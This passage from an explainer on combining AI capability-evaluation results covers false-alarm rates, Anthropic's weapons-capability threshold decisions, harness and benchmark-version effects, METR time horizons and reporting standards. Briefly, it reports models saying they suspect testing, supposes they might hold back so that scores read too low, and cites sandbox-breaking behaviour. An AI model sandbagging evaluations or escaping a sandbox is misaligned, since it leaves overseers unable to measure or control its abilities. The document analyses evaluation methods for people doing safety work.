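1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

A developer who acts on any single result will therefore put unnecessary safeguards on about a third of harmless models. Reducing that share to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of at most 0.64% on each test. The developer would have to raise the threshold on every test, and each test would then catch fewer dangerous models.

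Requiring all eight results creates the opposite risk. If a dangerous model has a 95% chance of crossing each line, it crosses all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the developer misses it 34% of the time. Real tests may well be less sensitive, so the next table assumes that each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and still flags a harmless one 5% of the time.

| Rule | Harmless model flagged | Dangerous model missed |
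|---|---|---|
| Any one of eight | 34% | under 0.001% |
| At least three of eight | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| All eight | almost never | 83% |

These figures, which seem to favour requiring three good results, hold only if all eight tests measure the same ability. Harmful tasks usually need several abilities, and three good results on planning are no evidence of laboratory skill. A sensible procedure is to combine the tests of each ability first, for example by requiring good results on two out of three, and then to require every ability that the task needs.

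The figures also assume that the tests' errors are independent. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. If that suspicion led a model to hold back, all eight scores could be too low at once, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

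How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. If it only leads to another test, a false-alarm rate of 34% may be acceptable. If it leads directly to restrictions, those restrictions affect harmless users. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards block most biology research tasks, so researchers who need that help have to apply for access to Mythos through their organisations.

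### Difficulty levels and paths to harm

*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, recommends a method that uses more of the information in the results than counting how many thresholds the model crossed. Evaluators sort the tests of one ability by difficulty, run each test several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

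The choice of rate can change which model looks more capable. Here are invented results for two models on five levels.

| Difficulty level | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Level at a 50% success rate | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Level at a 10% success rate | 4.5 | above 5 |

Model C is more capable by the 50% standard because it is more dependable on moderately hard tasks, while Model D is more capable by the 10% standard because it sometimes solves the hardest ones. The lower rate makes more sense for most dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can try again, but low rates are hard to measure. Two successes in 20 attempts give a rate of 10% with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%, so the difficulty level at which the curve crosses 10% may be quite uncertain.

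Irregular notes that the success rate usually falls as difficulty rises. It doesn't have to, because the people who assign the difficulty levels may find different things hard than the model does. If the success rate falls below 10%, rises above it and then falls below it again as difficulty increases, the evaluator needs a rule for which crossing counts.

The levels are then compared with a threat model, which describes how someone could cause the harm. It may include several paths, each with a minimum level for every ability it needs. An AI model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of at least one path. Suppose one path to a cyberattack needs level 4 at finding software flaws and level 3 at persuasion, while another needs only level 5 at finding flaws. A model with levels 4.5 and 2 cannot complete either path, but a modest improvement in either ability would let it complete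 one. The average of its two levels would not show how close it is to doing so.

Combining "every" within a path and "any" across paths describes danger better than either rule alone, but it still has to account for low success rates. If a path has three steps and the model succeeds at each 10% of the time, a single attempt at the whole path succeeds 0.1% of the time. But a user who can recognise success at each step and retry would need only about 30 attempts at individual steps, on average. So whether 10% is a worrying rate depends partly on whether the user can check the model's work.

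### The highest level detected

A simpler estimate is the highest danger level at which any test detects a capability. If tests detect it at levels 1, 2 and 4 but not at 3 or 5, the estimate is 4. The reasoning is that a test can easily miss a capability if the model refuses or the prompt is poor, but rarely detects one that isn't there.

Suppose each level has one test, which detects the ability with probability s if the model has reached that level and never gives a false alarm. The estimate can then be too low but never too high. For a model whose true level is 4, the probabilities are as follows.

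| Sensitivity of each test (s) | Estimate of 4 | Estimate of 3 | Estimate below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The estimator depends heavily on s, the test's sensitivity, which nobody knows for the tests that matter most. An evaluator can measure sensitivity only on models known to have the ability, and there may not yet be any such models at the highest levels. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has reached level 5, and the level 5 test doesn't detect the ability. The probability falls to 5% if the test's sensitivity is 95%, but only to 33% if its sensitivity is 50%.

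The assumption of no false alarms matters too. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a model whose true level is 2 would get too high an estimate 14% of the time, because any of the three tests above that level could give a false alarm. The estimate also can't exceed the level of the hardest test, so if the tests stop at level 3, a model at level 5 gets an estimate of at most 3.

### The 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4

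Anthropic used a similar principle in May 2025, when it assessed Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It tested snapshots of each model saved at different points in training and found that different snapshots did best in different areas. Anthropic compiled the scores achieved by any snapshot into one report for the decision-makers.

This is a cautious choice, because a later change in training could hide an ability without removing it. But it also inflates the score through random error. If five snapshots have the same true ability, the highest of their five scores will on average be about 1.2 standard errors above it. With a standard error of 3 points, that is roughly 3.5 points, enough to put a model over a nearby threshold.

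Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4 needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model. The company's Frontier Red Team wrote the report, its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised it, and its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then made the decision. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

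Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the biological tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it applied the safeguards provisionally and kept the option of removing them. It ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 and the need for the stricter ASL-4 for Opus 4.

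In the previous section's terms, Opus 4's result was inconclusive and the default was to protect. The tests may have had less influence on the decision than this suggests. After releasing the previous model, Anthropic had decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established a need for them. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards became necessary and to gain practice running them.

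### Did those tests measure the risk?

Each of Anthropic's 2025 tests had its own baseline, and some of the thresholds are hard to interpret. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a June 2025 review of eight developers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organisation Epoch AI give the example of a trial that compared people planning with the model's help and people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the baseline, which would be a score of 125%.

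If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible ratio is four, so no model could cross this line. Ho and Berg point out that the published description does not give the score range, so the line may make sense on another scale. But a reader cannot tell whether a low result is evidence of safety. An impossible line is harmless under the "any test" rule, since other tests can still trigger safeguards, but under the "every test" rule it would prevent safeguards from ever being triggered.

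Ho and Berg's broader objection is to public benchmarks with short answers, on which models had quickly matched or passed human experts' scores. A low score on these benchmarks is reassuring, but as with the multiple-choice test in the previous section, it is unclear what a high score means. Ho and Berg estimate that such benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Once models score well on them, a developer that relies mostly on benchmarks has little evidence for ruling a capability in or out.

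By Ho and Berg's count, Anthropic published ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI published four for o3 and o4-mini. More tests give more chances of a false alarm, so under the "any test" rule a developer that tests thoroughly would restrict harmless models more often than one that tests little.

Sceptics argue that weapons development depends on hands-on skill and access to laboratories, which none of these tests measured well. Ho and Berg take this objection seriously but think it may be overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to consider manual skill far more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. A later laboratory trial with 153 participants, mentioned in the first section, gave the sceptics some support, but it used models from mid-2025.

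Ho and Berg conclude that Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3. This is consistent with their criticisms because the decision required only that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous, and weak tests are a poor basis for either claiming danger or ruling it out.

### Six automated tests and two findings

The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 separates two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop novel ones. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

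Each automated test has a line above which Anthropic calls the result notable.

| Test | Threshold it informs | Line | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA screening | CB-1 | All 5 criteria on all 10 targets, by at least one method | All 5 criteria on 1 target |
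| RNA sequence design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 specialists; a higher line at the best specialist | Lower line crossed |
| Viral shell prediction | CB-2 | Simple use of an existing prediction program | Line crossed |

Two of the six thresholds are based on human performance, one on a computer program, and three on fixed success levels. An average of the six scores would therefore be meaningless, so the developer can only combine the verdicts on whether each score meets its threshold.

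Neither simple rule reproduces Anthropic's two findings. The next table uses the lower line for RNA design.

| Rule | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result over its line | Reached | Reached |
| Every result over its line | Not reached | Reached |
| Anthropic's judgement | Treated as reached | Not reached |

With the higher RNA line, the "every" rule would give "not reached" for both thresholds, which still doesn't match.

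For CB-1, the "every" rule fails because of the DNA screening test. Anthropic has little confidence in this test and plans to drop it from future system cards, because the automatic grader may reject approaches that would work and pass some that would not. Under a strict "every" rule, the least trustworthy of the four results would have determined the verdict, even though the other three supported the opposite conclusion.

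The two automated tests for CB-2 measure only a small part of what the threshold describes. Both use harmless research tasks, and their data is unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". A clear failure would have been good evidence against CB-2, but passing both tests could not establish that the model replaces a leading expert over a whole research programme.

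The RNA test may also underestimate the model. The specialists had two to three hours, and the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). A million tokens from the next version cost at most $40 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which is probably less than the cost of the specialists' time. In another condition, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model, and it improved on every measure.

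That comparison doesn't show how much a larger budget alone would help, because the graded reports could explain the improvement. A larger budget might have put the model above the higher threshold, but it probably would not have changed the CB-2 finding, since Anthropic did not rely on these tests to rule the capability out.

### What the experts added

The case against the model meeting the CB-2 definition came mainly from specialists who developed scenarios with it and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 meant it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Only a 4 corresponds to the CB-2 definition.

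The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. According to Anthropic, no expert it has tested has rated any model as equal to a world-leading expert.

The method of combining experts' ratings can matter a lot. The chemists' ratings of 3, 3 and 0 have an average of 2 but a median of 3. This difference doesn't affect CB-2, because nobody gave a 4. If the threshold were an average of 2.5, however, the chemist who gave a 0 would have decided the verdict. With only three raters, the evaluator also can't tell whether that chemist was unusually strict, used the model badly or noticed faults that the other two missed.

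Another exercise gave partly contrary evidence. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, while the biologists on the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

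This is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. But it is weak, because all five teams had the model and there was no comparison group without it. The sample was also too small to show a difference. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten. The specialists were also not the world-leading experts that the CB-2 definition refers to.

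Anthropic based its finding on four weaknesses it considers disqualifying. The model rarely produced novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published research, and often gave unrealistic estimates and plans for laboratory work. A team that needs the model in place of an expert may miss mistakes that an expert could catch.

Any one of these weaknesses is enough to keep the model below CB-2. That follows reasonably from the definition, because an adviser who makes serious mistakes that only an expert can catch does not replace the expert. But Anthropic had named only two of the four in its assessment of the previous model, Mythos 5, and added the other two after testing Mythos 5.1. A developer that can add disqualifying weaknesses after seeing the results will probably always find one, since every model has faults.

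The red teamers also generally used an earlier version without safety training. Anthropic observed similar weaknesses in this version and the final model, but suspects they were worse in the earlier one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. In 2025 it had collected the best scores from all snapshots to avoid underestimating a model, but here much of the evidence that the model fell short of dangerous capability came from a snapshot it suspects was weaker.

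Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5, which go further than those on its weaker models. This reduces the harm if the CB-2 finding is wrong, and it suggests that Anthropic saw more risk than its verdict of "not reached" conveys. In June 2026, Anthropic had called the same verdict for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

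### Is a written judgement good enough?

Anthropic's policy has moved towards judgements of this kind. According to hugobowne's summary in *Section 2*, the version adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes to the policy.

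The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the resulting judgement as "a function of vibes". Anthropic collects a lot of data, the numbers rise with each model, and the company then decides whether they have risen enough. He agrees that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, has not reached CB-2, but he wants to know what evaluation result would have changed that judgement. In a similar exercise with that model, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Without a stated threshold, a reader can see that this estimate has nearly doubled but can't tell how close it is to a level that would change the judgement.

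A numerical threshold would not remove the need for judgement. For example, one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for AI research is for AI to double the pace of the company's progress. Thezvi cites an estimate for Mythos 5.2 of 1.88 times the normal pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When the analysts refitted their statistical model 100 times, the estimate was 2 or higher in 32 of them.

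Anthropic's system card put the model below the threshold. Thezvi argues that the threshold should have counted as reached, because the data cannot rule out a doubling. The best estimate is below 2, so a developer who requires proof of the capability would say "not reached", while one who has to rule it out, as Anthropic tried to do for Opus 4 in 2025, would say "reached". A threshold of 2 therefore gives a verdict only if the policy also specifies whether the capability has to be proven or ruled out.

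According to thezvi, Anthropic announced in an investor filing the day after the release that it had met this threshold after all. Its reason was that the policy covers progress the company expects as well as what it has observed. The verdict therefore changed because of the rule's wording and a forecast, not a new test result.

For CB-2, a written judgement was the reasonable choice. The automated tests were too narrow to decide the question, and under the "any" rule, two results on harmless research tasks would have been enough to conclude that the model could replace the world's leading weapons specialists. The experts gave direct evidence on whether it could, and their reasons are specific enough for others to dispute. But Anthropic chose the experts and judged which weaknesses mattered, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Ho and Berg suggest giving more weight to outside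 evaluators for this reason. Anthropic drew the conclusion in the Mythos 5.1 assessment, although outside groups contributed. Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test, and Frontier Design Group helped run the crop exercise.

Anthropic could make such judgements easier to check by specifying in advance a result that would change its judgement. For instance, it could treat CB-2 as reached if at least two of ten specialists independently rate the model 4. Suppose each specialist has a 40% chance of giving that rating to a dangerous model and a 5% chance of giving it to a harmless one. The rule would detect a dangerous model 95% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 9% of the time. With only three specialists, as in the chemistry ratings, it would detect a dangerous model 35% of the time. The experts could still overrule the result by explaining their disagreement in writing, so readers would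 know they had done so.

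## Comparing verdicts across models, versions and evaluators

People usually compare a verdict with the verdict on an earlier model, on a competitor's model, or on the same model by another evaluator. Such a comparison is sound only if the two evaluations match in everything that could have changed the result. The table lists ten things to check, with examples from the epidemic task.

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch | How to measure its effect |
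|---|---|---|
| Claim | Human help allowed in one evaluation only | New runs |
| Tasks | One paper against ten papers | Compare shared tasks, or new runs |
| Criteria | A fall of 27–33% against 29–31% | Regrade stored outputs |
| Grader | An epidemiologist against an LLM judge | Regrade stored outputs |
| Weights | Equal against 60% on validating | Recalculate from stored marks |
| Aggregation rule | Average against all-pass | Recalculate from stored marks |
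| Cut score | 0.60 against 0.65 | Recalculate from stored marks |
| Tools | Internet access against none | New runs |
| Budget | Two hours against 24 hours | New runs |
| Attempts | One attempt against the best of three | Recalculate, if the marks for every attempt survive |

When two verdicts interpret a claim differently, the rest of the comparison can be irrelevant. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applied six approaches to defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A performance-based definition supported the claim, and three others did not. An economic definition required evidence about replacing workers, and the sixth approach rejects yes-or-no answers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so this is weak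 evidence about AGI, but it shows why more test results would not settle such a dispute.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose two evaluators agree on every mark for Models A and B. One weights the criteria equally and passes models that score 0.60 or more. The other gives the validating criterion 60% of the weight and requires 0.65. They reach different verdicts on both models, and recalculating with one change at a time shows whether the weights, the threshold or both caused each disagreement.

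| Weights | Cut score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.60 | 0.70, pass | 0.60, pass |
| 60% on validating | 0.60 | 0.40, fail | 0.633, pass |
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.70, pass | 0.60, fail |
| 60% on validating | 0.65 | 0.40, fail | 0.633, fail |

The verdicts on Model A differ because of the weights, and those on Model B because of the cut score. Finding these causes requires no new grading if the evaluators kept the marks. Krsteski and colleagues used saved marks to compare aggregation rules across whole benchmarks.

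Testing a change of grader requires both graders to mark the same outputs, while testing a change of tools or budget requires running the model again with everything else fixed. It's worth testing every combination of grader, tools and budget where possible, because the effect of one change can depend on another.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The *harness* is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

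The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
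| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores differ in both reasoning effort and harness, so only a comparison within a row isolates the effect of the harness, which ranges from 36 to 81 points. Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness and less than one point with the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 98% leaves almost no room for improvement.

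In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the news site TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness, while Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Sol would probably have scored higher with the Provider Adapter too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 7.8% and 99.9% do not come from those public games, so this result cannot show how large Astra's lead would be if both models used the Provider Adapter.

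OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these settings because its products do. Without them, it says, Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent comparison across companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound if the score is meant to show what customers get. A shared harness is better for ranking models, although it may be a greater handicap for models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning than for others. An evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous capability should use the set-up that gives the higher score, since a malicious user would choose it too. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

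### FrontierMath before and after its correction

A benchmark's tasks can change while its name stays the same. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
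| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Left unchanged | 172 | 31 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

In an earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. An error rate based on the mistakes people happen to notice can evidently be much too low.

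If all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 rejected correct answers, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 31 out of 50, or 62%, on version 1. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a Tier 4 score of 98%, and anyone who compares that with a version 1 score may mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in mathematical ability. The news aggregator backlist reports, in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, that the correction raised scores but left the order of models broadly similar. Version 1 conclusions about which model was better may still hold, but verdicts based on a fixed cut score need recalculating.

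Epoch keeps the old version online, labelled *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For the new version, it publishes the prompt, the list of changes, the software models can use and the limit of one million tokens per problem. Another evaluator needs these details to reproduce the tools and budget.

### METR's recalculated time horizons

A change in the formula can move results even when the tasks and the model's attempts stay the same. METR's 50% time horizon comes from a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time t that a task takes a skilled person:

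success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation included a penalty on steep curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calls the penalty a mistake and reports that removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models. The correction also changes the apparent rate of progress. For example, if the old calculation gave 5 hours for one model and 15 for its successor, and the correction cut only the second figure by 20%, the successor's horizon would be 2.4 times as long as the first model's instead of 3 times.

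The formula can also lower a model's 50% horizon when the model does better. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and METR has no tasks over 30 hours to pull the curve down.

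METR then tried other reasonable analyses of the same model.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Current formula, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

With a cut score of 8 hours, the model passes only in the first row. METR considers the adjustment for task lengths very uncertain, but it addresses a real problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) states that only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are estimates. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters even more than the formula and often leaves the result uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. For this model that would mean roughly 6 to 24 hours, so none of these analyses could settle whether it meets the 8-hour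 cut score.

To compare the formulas, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each formula to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. A curve with the same steepness for every model predicted them best. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also publishes its code and raw data, so others can repeat such checks.

### Linking scores from different tests

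If two evaluations did not match, an evaluator can sometimes still compare their scores, most simply by using the tasks they share. Suppose Model E solved 24 of the 50 problems in version 1 of Tier 4 (48%), and Model F solved 30 of the 43 in version 2 (70%). On the 31 unchanged problems, Model E solved 20 and Model F solved 21, so nearly all of the gap comes from the other problems. Comparing results on the shared problems is much fairer than comparing the published scores, although the shared problems may not be typical of the whole set and 31 is too few to detect a modest difference.

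Another way to link results across versions is to regrade old outputs with the new rubric or judge. If the new judge scores the old model's outputs 5 points lower than the old judge did, a 5-point drop for the next model under the new judge is not evidence of a decline. Regrading works only if the task is the same. An evaluator can regrade a stored answer against a corrected answer key, but if the question has changed, the model has to answer the new one.

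*Item response theory* (IRT), from educational testing, links tests by estimating the difficulty of the tasks and the ability of the models together. A common version gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A program searches for the values that make the observed marks most likely. METR's curve has the same form, but it uses human time as the difficulty instead of estimating it, and its steepness varies by model, not by task.

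In a small example, a = 1 and all the tasks within a test are equally difficult. One evaluator gives test 1 to Model E and a reference model, and another gives test 2 to Model F and the same reference model.

| | Reference model | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 50% | 73% | not tested |
| Test 2 | 27% | not tested | 50% |

Only differences matter on this scale, so we can set the reference model's ability to 0. Its 50% on test 1 gives that test a difficulty of 0, and its 27% on test 2 gives that test a difficulty of 1. Model E's 73% on test 1 then implies an ability of 1, and so does Model F's 50% on test 2. We therefore estimate that the two models are equally able, although their scores differ by 23 points.

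Linking adds error because the result depends on four scores instead of two. With 50 independent tasks in each test, the standard error of the difference in ability is about 0.6, so either model could be ahead by about 1.2 within a 95% interval, which is more than the gap in difficulty between the two tests.

The method also assumes that one ability explains all the results. Models A and B cast doubt on this, since one is better at running experiments and the other at validating them. Marks must be independent once ability is known, but a single crash can fail four criteria of the epidemic rubric, and IRT would count it as four pieces of evidence. Each task must also be equally difficult for all models of the same ability, which is false if one has memorised the answer. The reference model needs the same harness in both evaluations, or a change of harness will look like a change in difficulty.

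### Does a score need a theory of capability?

*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every evaluation depends on assumptions of this kind, usually unstated. Inferring a capability from a score requires some account of how the capability produces the score. A plain average treats all questions as equally informative, while IRT assumes that they differ in difficulty. A cognitive diagnostic model assumes a list of separate skills and a map of which skills each question needs. With this model, the evaluator must also decide whether a question needs all of its skills or any one of them, much like choosing between an all-pass rule and an "any" rule.

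These theories come from tests of people and treat mistakes as random. Jo and Wilson point out that an AI model's mistakes often depend systematically on the wording of the question, the settings and the earlier conversation. If one person writes all the questions in one style, the mistakes may not cancel out, no matter how many questions there are.

The researchers tested seven small open models on eight kinds of task, each with several wordings. Averages and IRT mostly ranked the models in the same order, but one model that was equally accurate on two tasks got a lower IRT ability estimate on the task with easier questions. The choice of skill map mattered more than the choice between averages and IRT. One analysis attributed poor film recommendations entirely to poor social reasoning. When the researchers reanalysed the same answers with world knowledge as a separate skill, they attributed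 some of the poor recommendations to that instead, and the estimates of social reasoning rose markedly.

One objection is that developers use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and need only a simple number. Another is that a benchmark should predict real-world results, whether or not its score can be interpreted as an ability. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but reply that people reuse scores for larger claims, and that unstated assumptions then mislead them. Their results suggest that the choice of theory affects model rankings less than it affects verdicts on individual sub-claims. An evaluator who reports that a model "fails at social reasoning" should therefore publish the skill map behind that verdict and, as Jo and Wilson recommend, try another plausible map.

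### What to publish

Readers can check a comparison only if each evaluator publishes enough information to recalculate its verdict. A short record for Model A could look like the one below, which uses invented details where earlier examples gave none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and conditions | Reproduces the school-closure result; no human help or authors' code; 24 hours; one attempt |
| Rubric | Version 1.2, ten criteria |
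| Marks | Criteria 1–7 met, 8–10 not met |
| Weights and rule | Fail if criterion 8 is not met; otherwise average the other nine equally |
| Cut score | At least 0.60, fixed on 3 March; testing began on 10 March |
| Grader | Named LLM judge and version; same mark as an expert on 180 of 200 criteria, kappa 0.75; passed 4 of 50 failures |
| Invalid runs | One server crash, rerun; no refusals or cheating |
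| Verdict | Fail |
| Alternatives | Without the gate: 0.70, pass. With 60% on validating and no gate: 0.40, fail |

The entry for invalid runs can matter as much as any other, as METR's three very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. The last row shows that the verdict depends on treating criterion 8 as essential, so readers can argue about that choice directly.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat, the test and its grading, how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, the human baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Among other things, a developer must name the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test, give the number of runs and the uncertainty, and report agreement between graders. It must also say what evidence would overturn its conclusion,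 how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Each criterion earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points. Information counts only if it is in the model report, so readers do not have to assemble it from several documents.

STREAM assesses reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Its criteria include summary statistics and results under alternative conditions, but not every individual mark, so a report could meet them without giving readers enough data to recalculate the verdict under other weights.

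*ReproScore* (Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical way to record the weights. The tool scores research software, not AI models, on how ready it is for someone else to run. It keeps the weights and gate thresholds in a small named, versioned file that an institution can publish and cite. When the institution revises the file, it can recalculate old scores from stored records without analysing the software again.

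The table compares the default weights with an example the researchers give for bioinformatics. The category scores are invented.

| Category | Score | Default weight | "bioinformatics-v1" weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing environment | 80 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Access to data | 40 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Documentation | 90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Portable code | 80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Signs of repeatability | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
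| Total | | 70 | 63 |

With a cut score of 65, the software passes under one file and fails under the other, and readers can tell from the version number which file applied. An evaluator of AI models would also need to version the criteria, the judge and the judge's prompt. Versioning makes scores comparable, but they can still be invalid. Across 423 software repositories, the readiness score had almost no correlation with whether the code ran.

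### Leaked answers and hazardous detail

Publishing the tasks lets outsiders find mistakes, but developers may then train models on the answers, deliberately or not. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and can compare results with and without the public ones. Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% lower on the private tasks alone, mainly because it did very well on a few public optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of work. A gap between public and private tasks can also come from leaked answers, so it is a reason to investigate.

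Keeping a test private also has drawbacks. Outsiders could not have checked most of FrontierMath's faulty problems, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it.

Publishing a question or model answer from a dangerous-capability test could help someone cause harm. STREAM lets developers withhold such details without losing credit if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust the body, so it should state specifically what it checked, such as "We reviewed the answer key and regraded 50 outputs", rather than just "We reviewed the evaluation".

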